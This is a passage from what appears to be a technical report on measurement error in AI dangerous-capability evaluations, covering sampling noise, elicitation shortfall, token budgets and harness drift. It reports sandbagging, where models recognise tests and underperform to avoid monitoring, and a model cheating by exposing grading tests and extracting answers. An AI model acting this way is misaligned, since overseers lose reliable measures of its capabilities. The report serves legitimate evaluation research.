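| 78 of 120 (invented) | 56% to 74% | 56% to 73% | 56% to 73% |

In the first row, the normal approximation implies that the model certainly cannot solve any challenge of this kind. In the second row, its interval includes success rates above 100%. By 120 tasks, the methods give nearly the same intervals. A third alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is safe but usually wider than necessary. For 11 successes in 12 tasks, it runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

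A better interval does not make a small suite precise. With 12 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is 14.4 points.

Small suites with grouped tasks are harder still. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Its hierarchical models estimate the success rates for each task, group and domain together, so results in one group inform the estimates for similar groups. The method is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since a single attempt at some agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars.

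Bayesian methods require a starting assumption, or prior. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using past experience with related models to choose a mildly informative prior, whereas Bowyer and colleagues prefer to treat all success rates as equally likely. The second choice seems safer for an alarm, because a prior based on the previous model pulls the new model's estimate towards the old score and would understate a sudden jump in capability.

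### Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds

Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if any of its attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

The number of attempts can matter as much as the model's ability:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 75 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
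|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 31% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 78% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model that solves a challenge once in 50 attempts on average will probably fail it if given 10 attempts and almost certainly solve it if given 200. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 75. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, and it warns that the results are not strictly comparable. Having fewer attempts would have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score relative to 2.5 Pro's, other things being equal, so it cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges and 2.5 Pro solved 6.

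A tester who has recorded every attempt can correct for different values of k. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a challenge once in 100 attempts, a random 75 of those attempts would have a 75% chance of including the success, so the challenge would count as 0.75 of a success in a comparison at 75 attempts.

The average success rate across a suite isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of all its attempts. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it will solve about 98% of the tasks given 200 attempts at each. If it always solves one task in 50 and never solves the others, it will still solve only 2% of the tasks.

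Taking the best of many attempts removes most run-to-run variation on tasks that the model solves fairly often, but not on tasks near the edge of its ability. With 200 attempts, a task with a success rate of about 0.35% per attempt has about a 50% chance of being solved at least once. The choice of tasks also still adds random error. When Qiu used a pilot test on other questions to correct the intervals for the mathematics problems, the correction worked for single attempts but not for the best of 16, where the corrected 95% intervals contained the true score as little as 76% of the time.

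*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes an alternative to best-of-k scores, which researchers call "pass@k". Testers estimate the average success rate with a Bayesian interval and add attempts until the interval is narrow enough. On several mathematics competitions, this method ranked models more consistently than pass@k and with fewer attempts. Testers still need a best-of-k score if the threat is an attacker who can make 200 attempts and needs only one to succeed. The developer has to set the limit score for the same number of attempts as the test uses, because a model that scores 70% on one attempt is much more capable than one that scores 70% on the best of 200.

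Google uses another best-of-several rule to test AI research ability. It gives the model 32 hours per RE-Bench task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and counts only the best. To estimate the uncertainty, Google ran 24 attempts at each task, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and recorded the highest score in each sample. The spread of these maximums gives a 95% interval. For one task, in which the model cannot see its scores and so cannot choose its best attempt, Google used the average instead.

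If the draws are with replacement, as is usual for a bootstrap, about 49% of the samples include the best of the 24 attempts, and the 95% interval for a single task runs from the fifth-best attempt to the best. The interval cannot extend above the best attempt Google saw, although another 16 attempts might produce a better one. It covers only run-to-run variation on the chosen tasks, not how the model would do on other research problems.

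### Grading errors

Grading a capture-the-flag task is mostly mechanical, because the model either submits the hidden text or doesn't. It requires judgement when a model finds an unintended shortcut, as Gemini 3 Pro did twice. Grading written answers requires much more judgement, and developers increasingly use another language model to do it.

A grader that makes more mistakes in one direction shifts the whole score. Suppose a model truly solves 65% of its tasks, but the grader rejects 10% of the correct solutions and accepts 5% of the failures. The reported score will be about 60%:

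**0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.6025**

Adding tasks would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong number. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on a language model's raw grades and offers corrections for small samples. The developer can estimate the grader's two error rates by having people check some of the grader's decisions. If it knows the rates, it can work back from 60.25% to 65%. If only a few decisions have been checked, the rates are uncertain, and the margin should account for that.

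### The two terms for the running example

The developer attempts each of the 120 tasks once and treats them as independent. It uses the standard error for a score of 50%, 4.6 points, because the standard error is no larger at any other score the next model might get. The dangerous error is a score that is too low, so the developer allows for the lowest 5% of results by multiplying the standard error by 1.645. This gives an allowance of 7.5 points, or nine tasks, for task sampling and run-to-run variation. The multiplier of 1.96 that NRC staff defended for reactors would make it 8.9 points.

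Grading adds a separate term, assumed to be 2 points. Isolated grading mistakes are already part of the 7.5 points, because they contribute to the same variation in pass-or-fail results. The 2 points cover mistakes that affect many tasks at once, such as when reviewers are slightly too strict about shortcuts in one round of testing and slightly too lenient in the next. The two terms are independent, so the developer can later combine them by root-sum-square.

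Chance alone could explain the gap between the newest model's 65% and the limit score. If every success rate was equally likely before the test, there is about an 11% probability that the model's true rate on tasks of this kind is above 70%. Luettgau and colleagues argue for basing decisions on probabilities like this one. They point out that, with a threshold of 25%, few people would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous.

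## Errors that make a model look weaker than it is

Running a test a hundred times gives a precise average, but the average is still too low if the model had poor tools every time. Weak prompts, missing tools and tight limits stop a model from solving tasks it could otherwise solve. They rarely help it solve a task beyond its ability, although a careless setup can leave a shortcut open. If a model breaks into a test machine, the tester therefore knows that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with that setup.

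*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that an evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but can't give an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the model's best performance. Elicitation is the effort to get that performance, and the elicitation shortfall is the gap between the measured score and what a determined user could get from the same model today.

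The shortfall always makes the score too low, so the developer has to add it to the margin in full, as nuclear engineers do with a one-directional error. Suppose the shortfall is 8 percentage points and the allowance for random error is 7.5. An average run is then 8 points too low, and an unlucky one can be 15.5 points too low. Combining the two by root-sum-square would give a margin of 11.0 points, which is 4.5 points too small.

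### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

The most dramatic measurement is an old one from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart recount that a project called Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them in several.

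METR (2024) found a much smaller effect on 195 moderately easy tasks, few of which concerned security. With a simple setup, GPT-4 solved 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step so that a second model, trained on human ratings, could pick the best. The score rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Two popular open-source agents using the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simple setup, so choosing a poor ready-made agent can also lower a model's score.

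The two results probably differ because METR started with a simple agent that could already run commands and Python scripts, which suited most of its tasks. A developer that has spent a year adapting its harness to cyber tasks can reasonably expect a gap closer to METR's 8 points than to Naptime's 66. But both figures come from models several generations old, and METR thought its figure might understate the gap for dangerous abilities, which OpenAI had less reason to develop in training.

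*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a cyber benchmark. A ratio like this is hard to use when setting the margin between an alarm threshold and a hard limit. It could turn a score of 5% into 21.5%, but a model that already solves 65% of the tasks can't do 4.3 times as well.

A lack of fine-tuning can lower a model's score more than a lack of tools. METR also tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. It solved 5% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the June 2023 release. The increase was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the earlier version, so the true gap was probably smaller. Still, a developer that tests a model partway through training should first fine-tune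 it to follow instructions and use tools.

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* expresses the gain from a new tool or fine-tuning method as the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. This unit is convenient for developers that state their margins in effective compute.

To keep refusals from lowering the score, developers usually test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that such a version may still have some aversion to dangerous tasks, and suggests including some of these tasks in the helpful-only training to remove that aversion.

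Open refusals are the easiest part of the shortfall to put an upper limit on, because testers can count them. If the model refused 5 of the 120 invented tasks, refusals lowered its score by at most 4.2 percentage points. A low-effort attempt is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary failure until someone reads the transcript.

### Token budgets

When METR tested GPT-4, extra tokens stopped helping by the time an agent had used 500,000 on a task. On cyber tasks, extra tokens now help beyond that point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, gave models much larger token budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow.

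The first row below comes from that work and the others from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study that covers more subjects.

| Test | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | 10 million to 50 million | Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with the larger budget |
| Length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours of a skilled person's work |
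| Software engineering tasks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematical and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| HealthBench, a test on health care | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

On the cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. The 8-point gain between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which is 2.3 doublings, averages about 3.4 points per doubling. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. A developer therefore can't interpret a score without knowing the budget.

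A small token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer need more tokens. AISI estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. If the hardest tasks in the invented suite are also the longest, a tight budget will hide progress on the tasks most likely to separate a score of 65% from one of 70%.

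Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a shortfall measured on last year's model is likely to understate the shortfall for this year's. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to measure its published trend in cyber ability, a doubling in task length every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Even the 100 million tokens in Anterola and colleagues' proposed floor may be too few, since AISI expected Claude Mythos Preview to improve further with more.

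More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. They help much less when feedback is weak, which may explain the HealthBench result. AISI also points to results from METR that suggest the gains may not hold for all software tasks. A developer can check its own suite by plotting the score against the token budget. If the curve flattens well before the cap, the budget explains little or none of the shortfall. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the reported score is a lower bound.

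Larger token budgets are not very expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. At the average price, one attempt at each of 120 tasks would cost about $1,200. Repeated attempts multiply that cost, but a developer that avoids this expense has to widen the margin between its alarm threshold and the hard limit.

### Estimating the shortfall

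A developer can estimate the shortfall by comparing its standard setup with a much more intensive one on some of the tasks, then adding an allowance for untried methods. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025.

In the running example, the standard setup already uses a helpful-only model and 50 million tokens per attempt. The developer draws 60 of the 120 tasks at random and runs the model ten times on each. A separate team then spends several weeks on new prompts and tools, fine-tunes the model on similar tasks, raises the budget to 100 million tokens per attempt, and runs it ten times on each of the same 60 tasks.

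The team must not develop its prompts and tools on the tasks it will use for the comparison. A setup fitted to particular tasks will do better on those than on others, which is why METR kept its test tasks separate. The developer should also not try to save money by retrying only the tasks that the model failed. The model would pass some of them on a second attempt even with the standard setup, and the developer would mistake luck for better elicitation.

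Suppose the intensive setup raises the success rate by 30 points on six of the tasks and makes no difference on the other 54. The average gain is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The developer adds 1.645 standard errors in case the true gain is larger, which brings the figure to about 5 points.

The remaining adjustments are less certain. The last doubling of the token budget added one point, so two more doublings, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, would add about two points if the trend continued. The developer adds another point to account for prompts and tools that its team didn't think of.

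| Part of the shortfall | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the intensive setup | 3 | Measured on 60 tasks |
| Uncertainty about that gain | 2 | 1.645 standard errors |
| Still larger token budgets | 2 | Extrapolated from the last doubling |
| Prompts and tools that nobody tried | 1 | Judgement |
| Total | 8 | |

The total of 8 points equals about ten tasks. Listing the parts separately lets a reviewer challenge the last point without revisiting the measurements. A less cautious developer could combine the uncertainty about the gain with the random errors by root-sum-square.

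An eight-point margin would be too small if the standard setup allowed only 10 million tokens. AISI's results suggest that on a similar suite, the small token budget alone could lower scores by about that much.

The newest model in the example scored 65%. Adding the 8 points gives 73%, which is above the limit score of 70%. This is a good reason to run the intensive setup on all 120 tasks now, but it doesn't establish that the model has passed the limit. The 8 points include some deliberate caution, and adding only the measured gain of 3 points gives 68%. If the developer corrects the model's score in this way, it must leave the corrected part out of the margin, or it will count the same error twice.

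The same mistake is possible with the limit score. The 8 points belong in the margin only if 70% refers to the score a determined user could get from the model. If the specialists chose 70% after watching what models could do in the standard setup, the limit score already allows for the shortfall.

Outsiders rarely have enough information to do any of this themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. In all three, the list of elicitation conditions was among the less developed items. Developers may also doubt their own elicitation. In Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, a heading under the sabotage tests reads "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

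### How capable the attacker is

The intensive setup may be better than anything a real attacker would build. If so, adding the whole shortfall makes the alarm go off too early. Redwood Research argues that this depends on how the testers' labour and skills compare with those of the people they stand in for. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model and be more skilled than them. Against such attackers, the developer could reasonably drop the allowance for methods that nobody tried.

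Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but doubt they can match a state. A state might not bother with a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model let it automate attacks on a large scale. They also think current evaluations are very likely to miss some of what attackers could do.

The hard limit in the running example concerns a programmer with no security training. He is unlikely to spend weeks fine-tuning a model, and he can't do so without the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. But he can download prompts and tools that more skilled people have published, and he can afford $10 an attempt. The developer could therefore repeat the intensive test without fine-tuning and use the resulting gain instead of the 3 points. This would no longer be safe if the developer published the weights or someone stole them, because the programmer could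 then use a version that someone else had fine-tuned.

The token budget also depends on the assumed attacker. Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A criminal seeking profit has little reason to go far beyond the budget with the lowest cost per success, so a developer concerned only with such criminals could stop extrapolating there. A state with one valuable target might pay far more.

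Some people will use even a good setup badly, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. A developer that has already allowed for this in its limit score can't allow for it again by reducing the shortfall.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do badly because it recognises a test and holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They could then lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either because someone told them to or by their own choice. A model might do this to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

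Researchers have measured evaluation awareness better than its effects. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model regards a situation as a test and that this influences a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's audits of behaviour found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

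The 43% figure can't be converted into points on a test, because it comes from audits of how the model behaves rather than tests of what it can do, and a model that notices a test may still try its hardest. Noticing the test can even raise the model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

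Gemini 4 Argon presents a similar difficulty. Google DeepMind's assessment of the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. In thezvi, Mowshowitz describes the model's evaluation awareness as "much higher" and says it is unclear how much this affects the results, with evidence in both directions.

A margin can't correct for a model that deliberately scores low. Margins work when the error has a limited size that doesn't depend on where the alarm is, but this model can underperform by as much as it needs to stay below the alarm. If it could solve 90% of the tasks, it could solve only 55% to stay below an alarm at 60%, or 44% if the developer moved the alarm to 45%. It could stay below any alarm except one at zero, which would go off for every model.

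The developer needs separate evidence that the model is not holding back. Redwood Research suggests looking for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks while solving harder ones, or a score well below the trend set by earlier models. A model that holds back on only a few tasks is more likely to produce such a pattern. If it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit, because developers work hard to improve the same skills for legitimate uses. These checks are weaker for abilities that developers can't predict well.

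Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself is a more direct check. The developer trains the model on some tasks, rewarding good performance, and tests it on others. A large improvement after a little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. This works only if the model would also hold back on the training tasks, so that training can correct it, and if the human or automated graders can recognise a poor effort. Barnett and Thiergart also note that a model might be able to find kinds of security flaw that no human has discovered, and developers have no examples of those to train on.

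Redwood Research's analysis assumed that the models of the time could not carry out carefully targeted sandbagging. Anthropic's later warning makes that assumption less safe for current models. If fine-tuning and the other checks give good reason to believe that little underperformance remains, a margin can cover it, as it covers other imperfect elicitation. The running example allows 8 points on the assumption that the developer has done these checks and found no sign of targeted sandbagging.

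## How scores drift when harnesses, prompts and model versions change

The allowances for chance and weak elicitation assume that the developer gives every model the same test. But engineers update the harness, repair tasks and move to new computers between one model and the next. Any of these changes can raise or lower a score while the model's ability stays the same.

To separate drift from a change in the model, the developer has to hold either the model or the harness fixed. Suppose the previous model solved 66 of 120 tasks (55%) and the newest one solves 78 (65%), but the harness changed in between. The developer runs the previous model in the new harness, where it solves 70 tasks (58.3%). Its weights haven't changed, so the new harness seems to account for 3.3 of the 10 percentage points, and the new model's greater ability for the other 6.7.

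One extra run can't settle this, because chance alone could produce a difference of 3.3 points. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run the researchers picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the temperature set to zero. A check for drift therefore needs several runs, or several attempts at each task.

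### One model in two harnesses

The largest measured effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to its publication *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one came from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but changing the harness could have the same effect on a test that does.

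| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 points in the other harness. A developer who tested this setting only in that harness would have concluded that it hardly matters.

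OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier events instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

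ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue". The Decoder reported that he considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly stated.

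Readers don't always notice which harness a score came from. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra got 62.7% on the Standard harness, which was the one used for Sol, so the change of harness accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

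An alarm should normally use the harness that gets more out of the model, because attackers can use the same features as other customers. In this case, a developer that relied on the Standard harness would have had an elicitation shortfall of at least 37 points.

### Computers and prompts

The computers that run a test can also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, under six settings for memory and processing power. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended resources and stopped any task that exceeded them. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest setting.

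Most of that gain came from letting the model try methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, rather than from preventing crashes. When the engineers raised the limit to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely moved because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Counting every crashed task as a success would therefore give the wrong correction.

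Memory limits also affect some models more than others. On one statistics task, some models first install standard data-science packages, which use up the memory before the models write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they have not measured this properly. They recommend scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models until the tester has documented and matched the configurations.

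Their remedy is to guarantee each task a set amount of memory and processing power, and to have the system stop the task at a higher limit. The tester chooses the gap between the two levels so that scores at each differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench used this method in version 4.0 to recalibrate time, memory and processing power.

A prompt can influence a score because it contains more than the question. For FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* recommends making a plan first and warns the model that it must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. It also requires the answer as a Python function without comments. If a tester changed one of these instructions, a model might plan less, stop sooner or submit a correct answer in an unusable form.

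Some models are more sensitive to such changes than others. METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It compared five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR took this as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference.

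METR's comparison does not separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the rest of the software. A developer can do that by writing several prompts with the same meaning and running them on the same tasks. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the developer can average over several prompts in every test. Using one fixed prompt would keep the scores comparable, but they might all be too low if that prompt suits the model badly.

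### Changes to the tasks

METR revised its tasks at the same time as it changed the software. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The table shows its old and new estimates for seven of the models it retested.

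| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

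METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The changes are no larger than its wide confidence intervals would suggest, but they affect the trend. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. A developer that bases its growth allowance on such a trend would have to increase the allowance even though the models had not changed.

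Faulty tasks usually lower scores, because the test rejects correct answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores then rose, while their ranking stayed similar. The similar ranking is reassuring for anyone comparing models, but an alarm depends on the score itself.

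Suppose 6 of the 120 cyber tasks have a faulty checker that rejects the right answer. A model that can solve 70% of the tasks will score about 66.5%, because it loses about four correct solutions. If the developer repairs the checkers, the score will rise by 3.5 points without any gain in ability.

Leaked tasks can raise scores, since a model may have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI also tests models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It records solutions found elsewhere, partly because they may end up in later models' training data. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of these problems.

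Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing a model's results on public and private tasks. METR (2026) tried this on its own suite, about 15% of which is public. Removing the public tasks changed the time horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this drop mostly reflects the influence of a few tasks on the estimate rather than a leak. Nearly all the difference came from the RE-Bench tasks, which reward optimisation, and Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work in general. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

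ARC Prize watches for changes in the gap between results on its public and "semi-private" tasks. It has to send the semi-private tasks to AI companies' servers to test their models, and it accepts that some may leak over time, although the companies agree not to keep the data. If results on the semi-private tasks move closer to results on the public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. ARC Prize also replaces the whole benchmark about once a year.

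A leak makes the alarm go off too early, which is inconvenient but safe. Overestimating the leak's effect when correcting for it can be dangerous. For example, if a developer attributes a 10-point rise to leaked tasks and raises the limit score by 10 points, but the leak accounts for only 4 points of the rise, the new limit score is 6 points too high.

### Scoring rules, graders and calculations

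A model that exploits a fault in a test can get very different scores depending on how the tester counts those attempts. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

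| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

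A simple percentage is less sensitive to the rule. If the newest model in the running example cheated on 6 of the 78 tasks it solved, its score is 65% if the developer counts those tasks as successes, 60% if it counts them as failures, and 63.2% if it leaves them out. That 5-point range can still determine whether a model sets off an alarm.

In a cyber test, there is a good case for counting cheating as success unless the shortcut was trivial, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is a form of hacking. The developer has to score old and new models by the same rule, whichever it chooses. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording also influence how often a model cheats, so a clearer warning against shortcuts could change the score.

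Replacing the language model that grades the answers can have a similar effect. In the earlier grading example, a model that truly solves 65% of its tasks scores only 60.3%, because the grader rejects 10% of its correct solutions. If a new grader rejects only 4% of them but is otherwise the same, the score rises to 64.2%. To measure this effect without rerunning the model, the developer can have both graders mark its saved answers. Specialists then need to check the answers on which the graders disagree, since the newer grader isn't necessarily more accurate.

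Even the calculation can move a result after the test is over. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^β)**

The parameter β sets how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's calculation penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer time horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the time horizon. Removing the penalty cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

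The corrected calculation is odd too, because it can give strictly better results a lower score. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them makes it drop more steeply. An alarm on the plain percentage of tasks solved avoids this problem. If a developer prefers a fitted quantity, it should keep the raw results so that it can recalculate every old score after a correction.

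### Hosted models that change under one name

Outside testers usually reach a model through its developer's servers, and the developer can replace the model version while keeping the same name. In the safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots, so they may differ slightly from those in older documents. A tester that uses such a model as its reference may see the score change because the version changed, and mistakenly blame the harness. A company can also add or tighten a filter on dangerous requests without changing the weights, and a cyber score may then fall because the filter blocks more of the model's attempts.

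Dated version names help as long as the company keeps the old versions available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its first series, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It tested o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in its old software before the models became unavailable. A developer, by contrast, can store the weights of its own older models and run them whenever it likes. It should also store the software that runs them, since changes to that software can affect the answers.

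### Measuring and correcting drift

The developer first pins versions, fixing and recording every part of the test: the model snapshot, the tasks, the prompts, the harness, the software libraries, the limits on time, tokens and memory, and the grader. ARC Prize creates a configuration file for each model, with its name, reasoning levels and token limits. Epoch AI gives the exact versions of eight mathematics libraries but specifies the hardware only as typical for 2025. Because it stops any piece of code after 30 seconds, a faster computer could finish a calculation that a slower one could not.

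When part of the evaluation has to change, the developer changes one part at a time and runs a reference model before and after each change. If the developer replaces the harness and a quarter of the tasks together and the score falls by 4 points, it can't tell which change was responsible.

METR's move to Inspect shows how to separate two changes with side-by-side runs. It ran five models on the old tasks in both pieces of software, and three of them on the new tasks as well. These are the time horizons in minutes:

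| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
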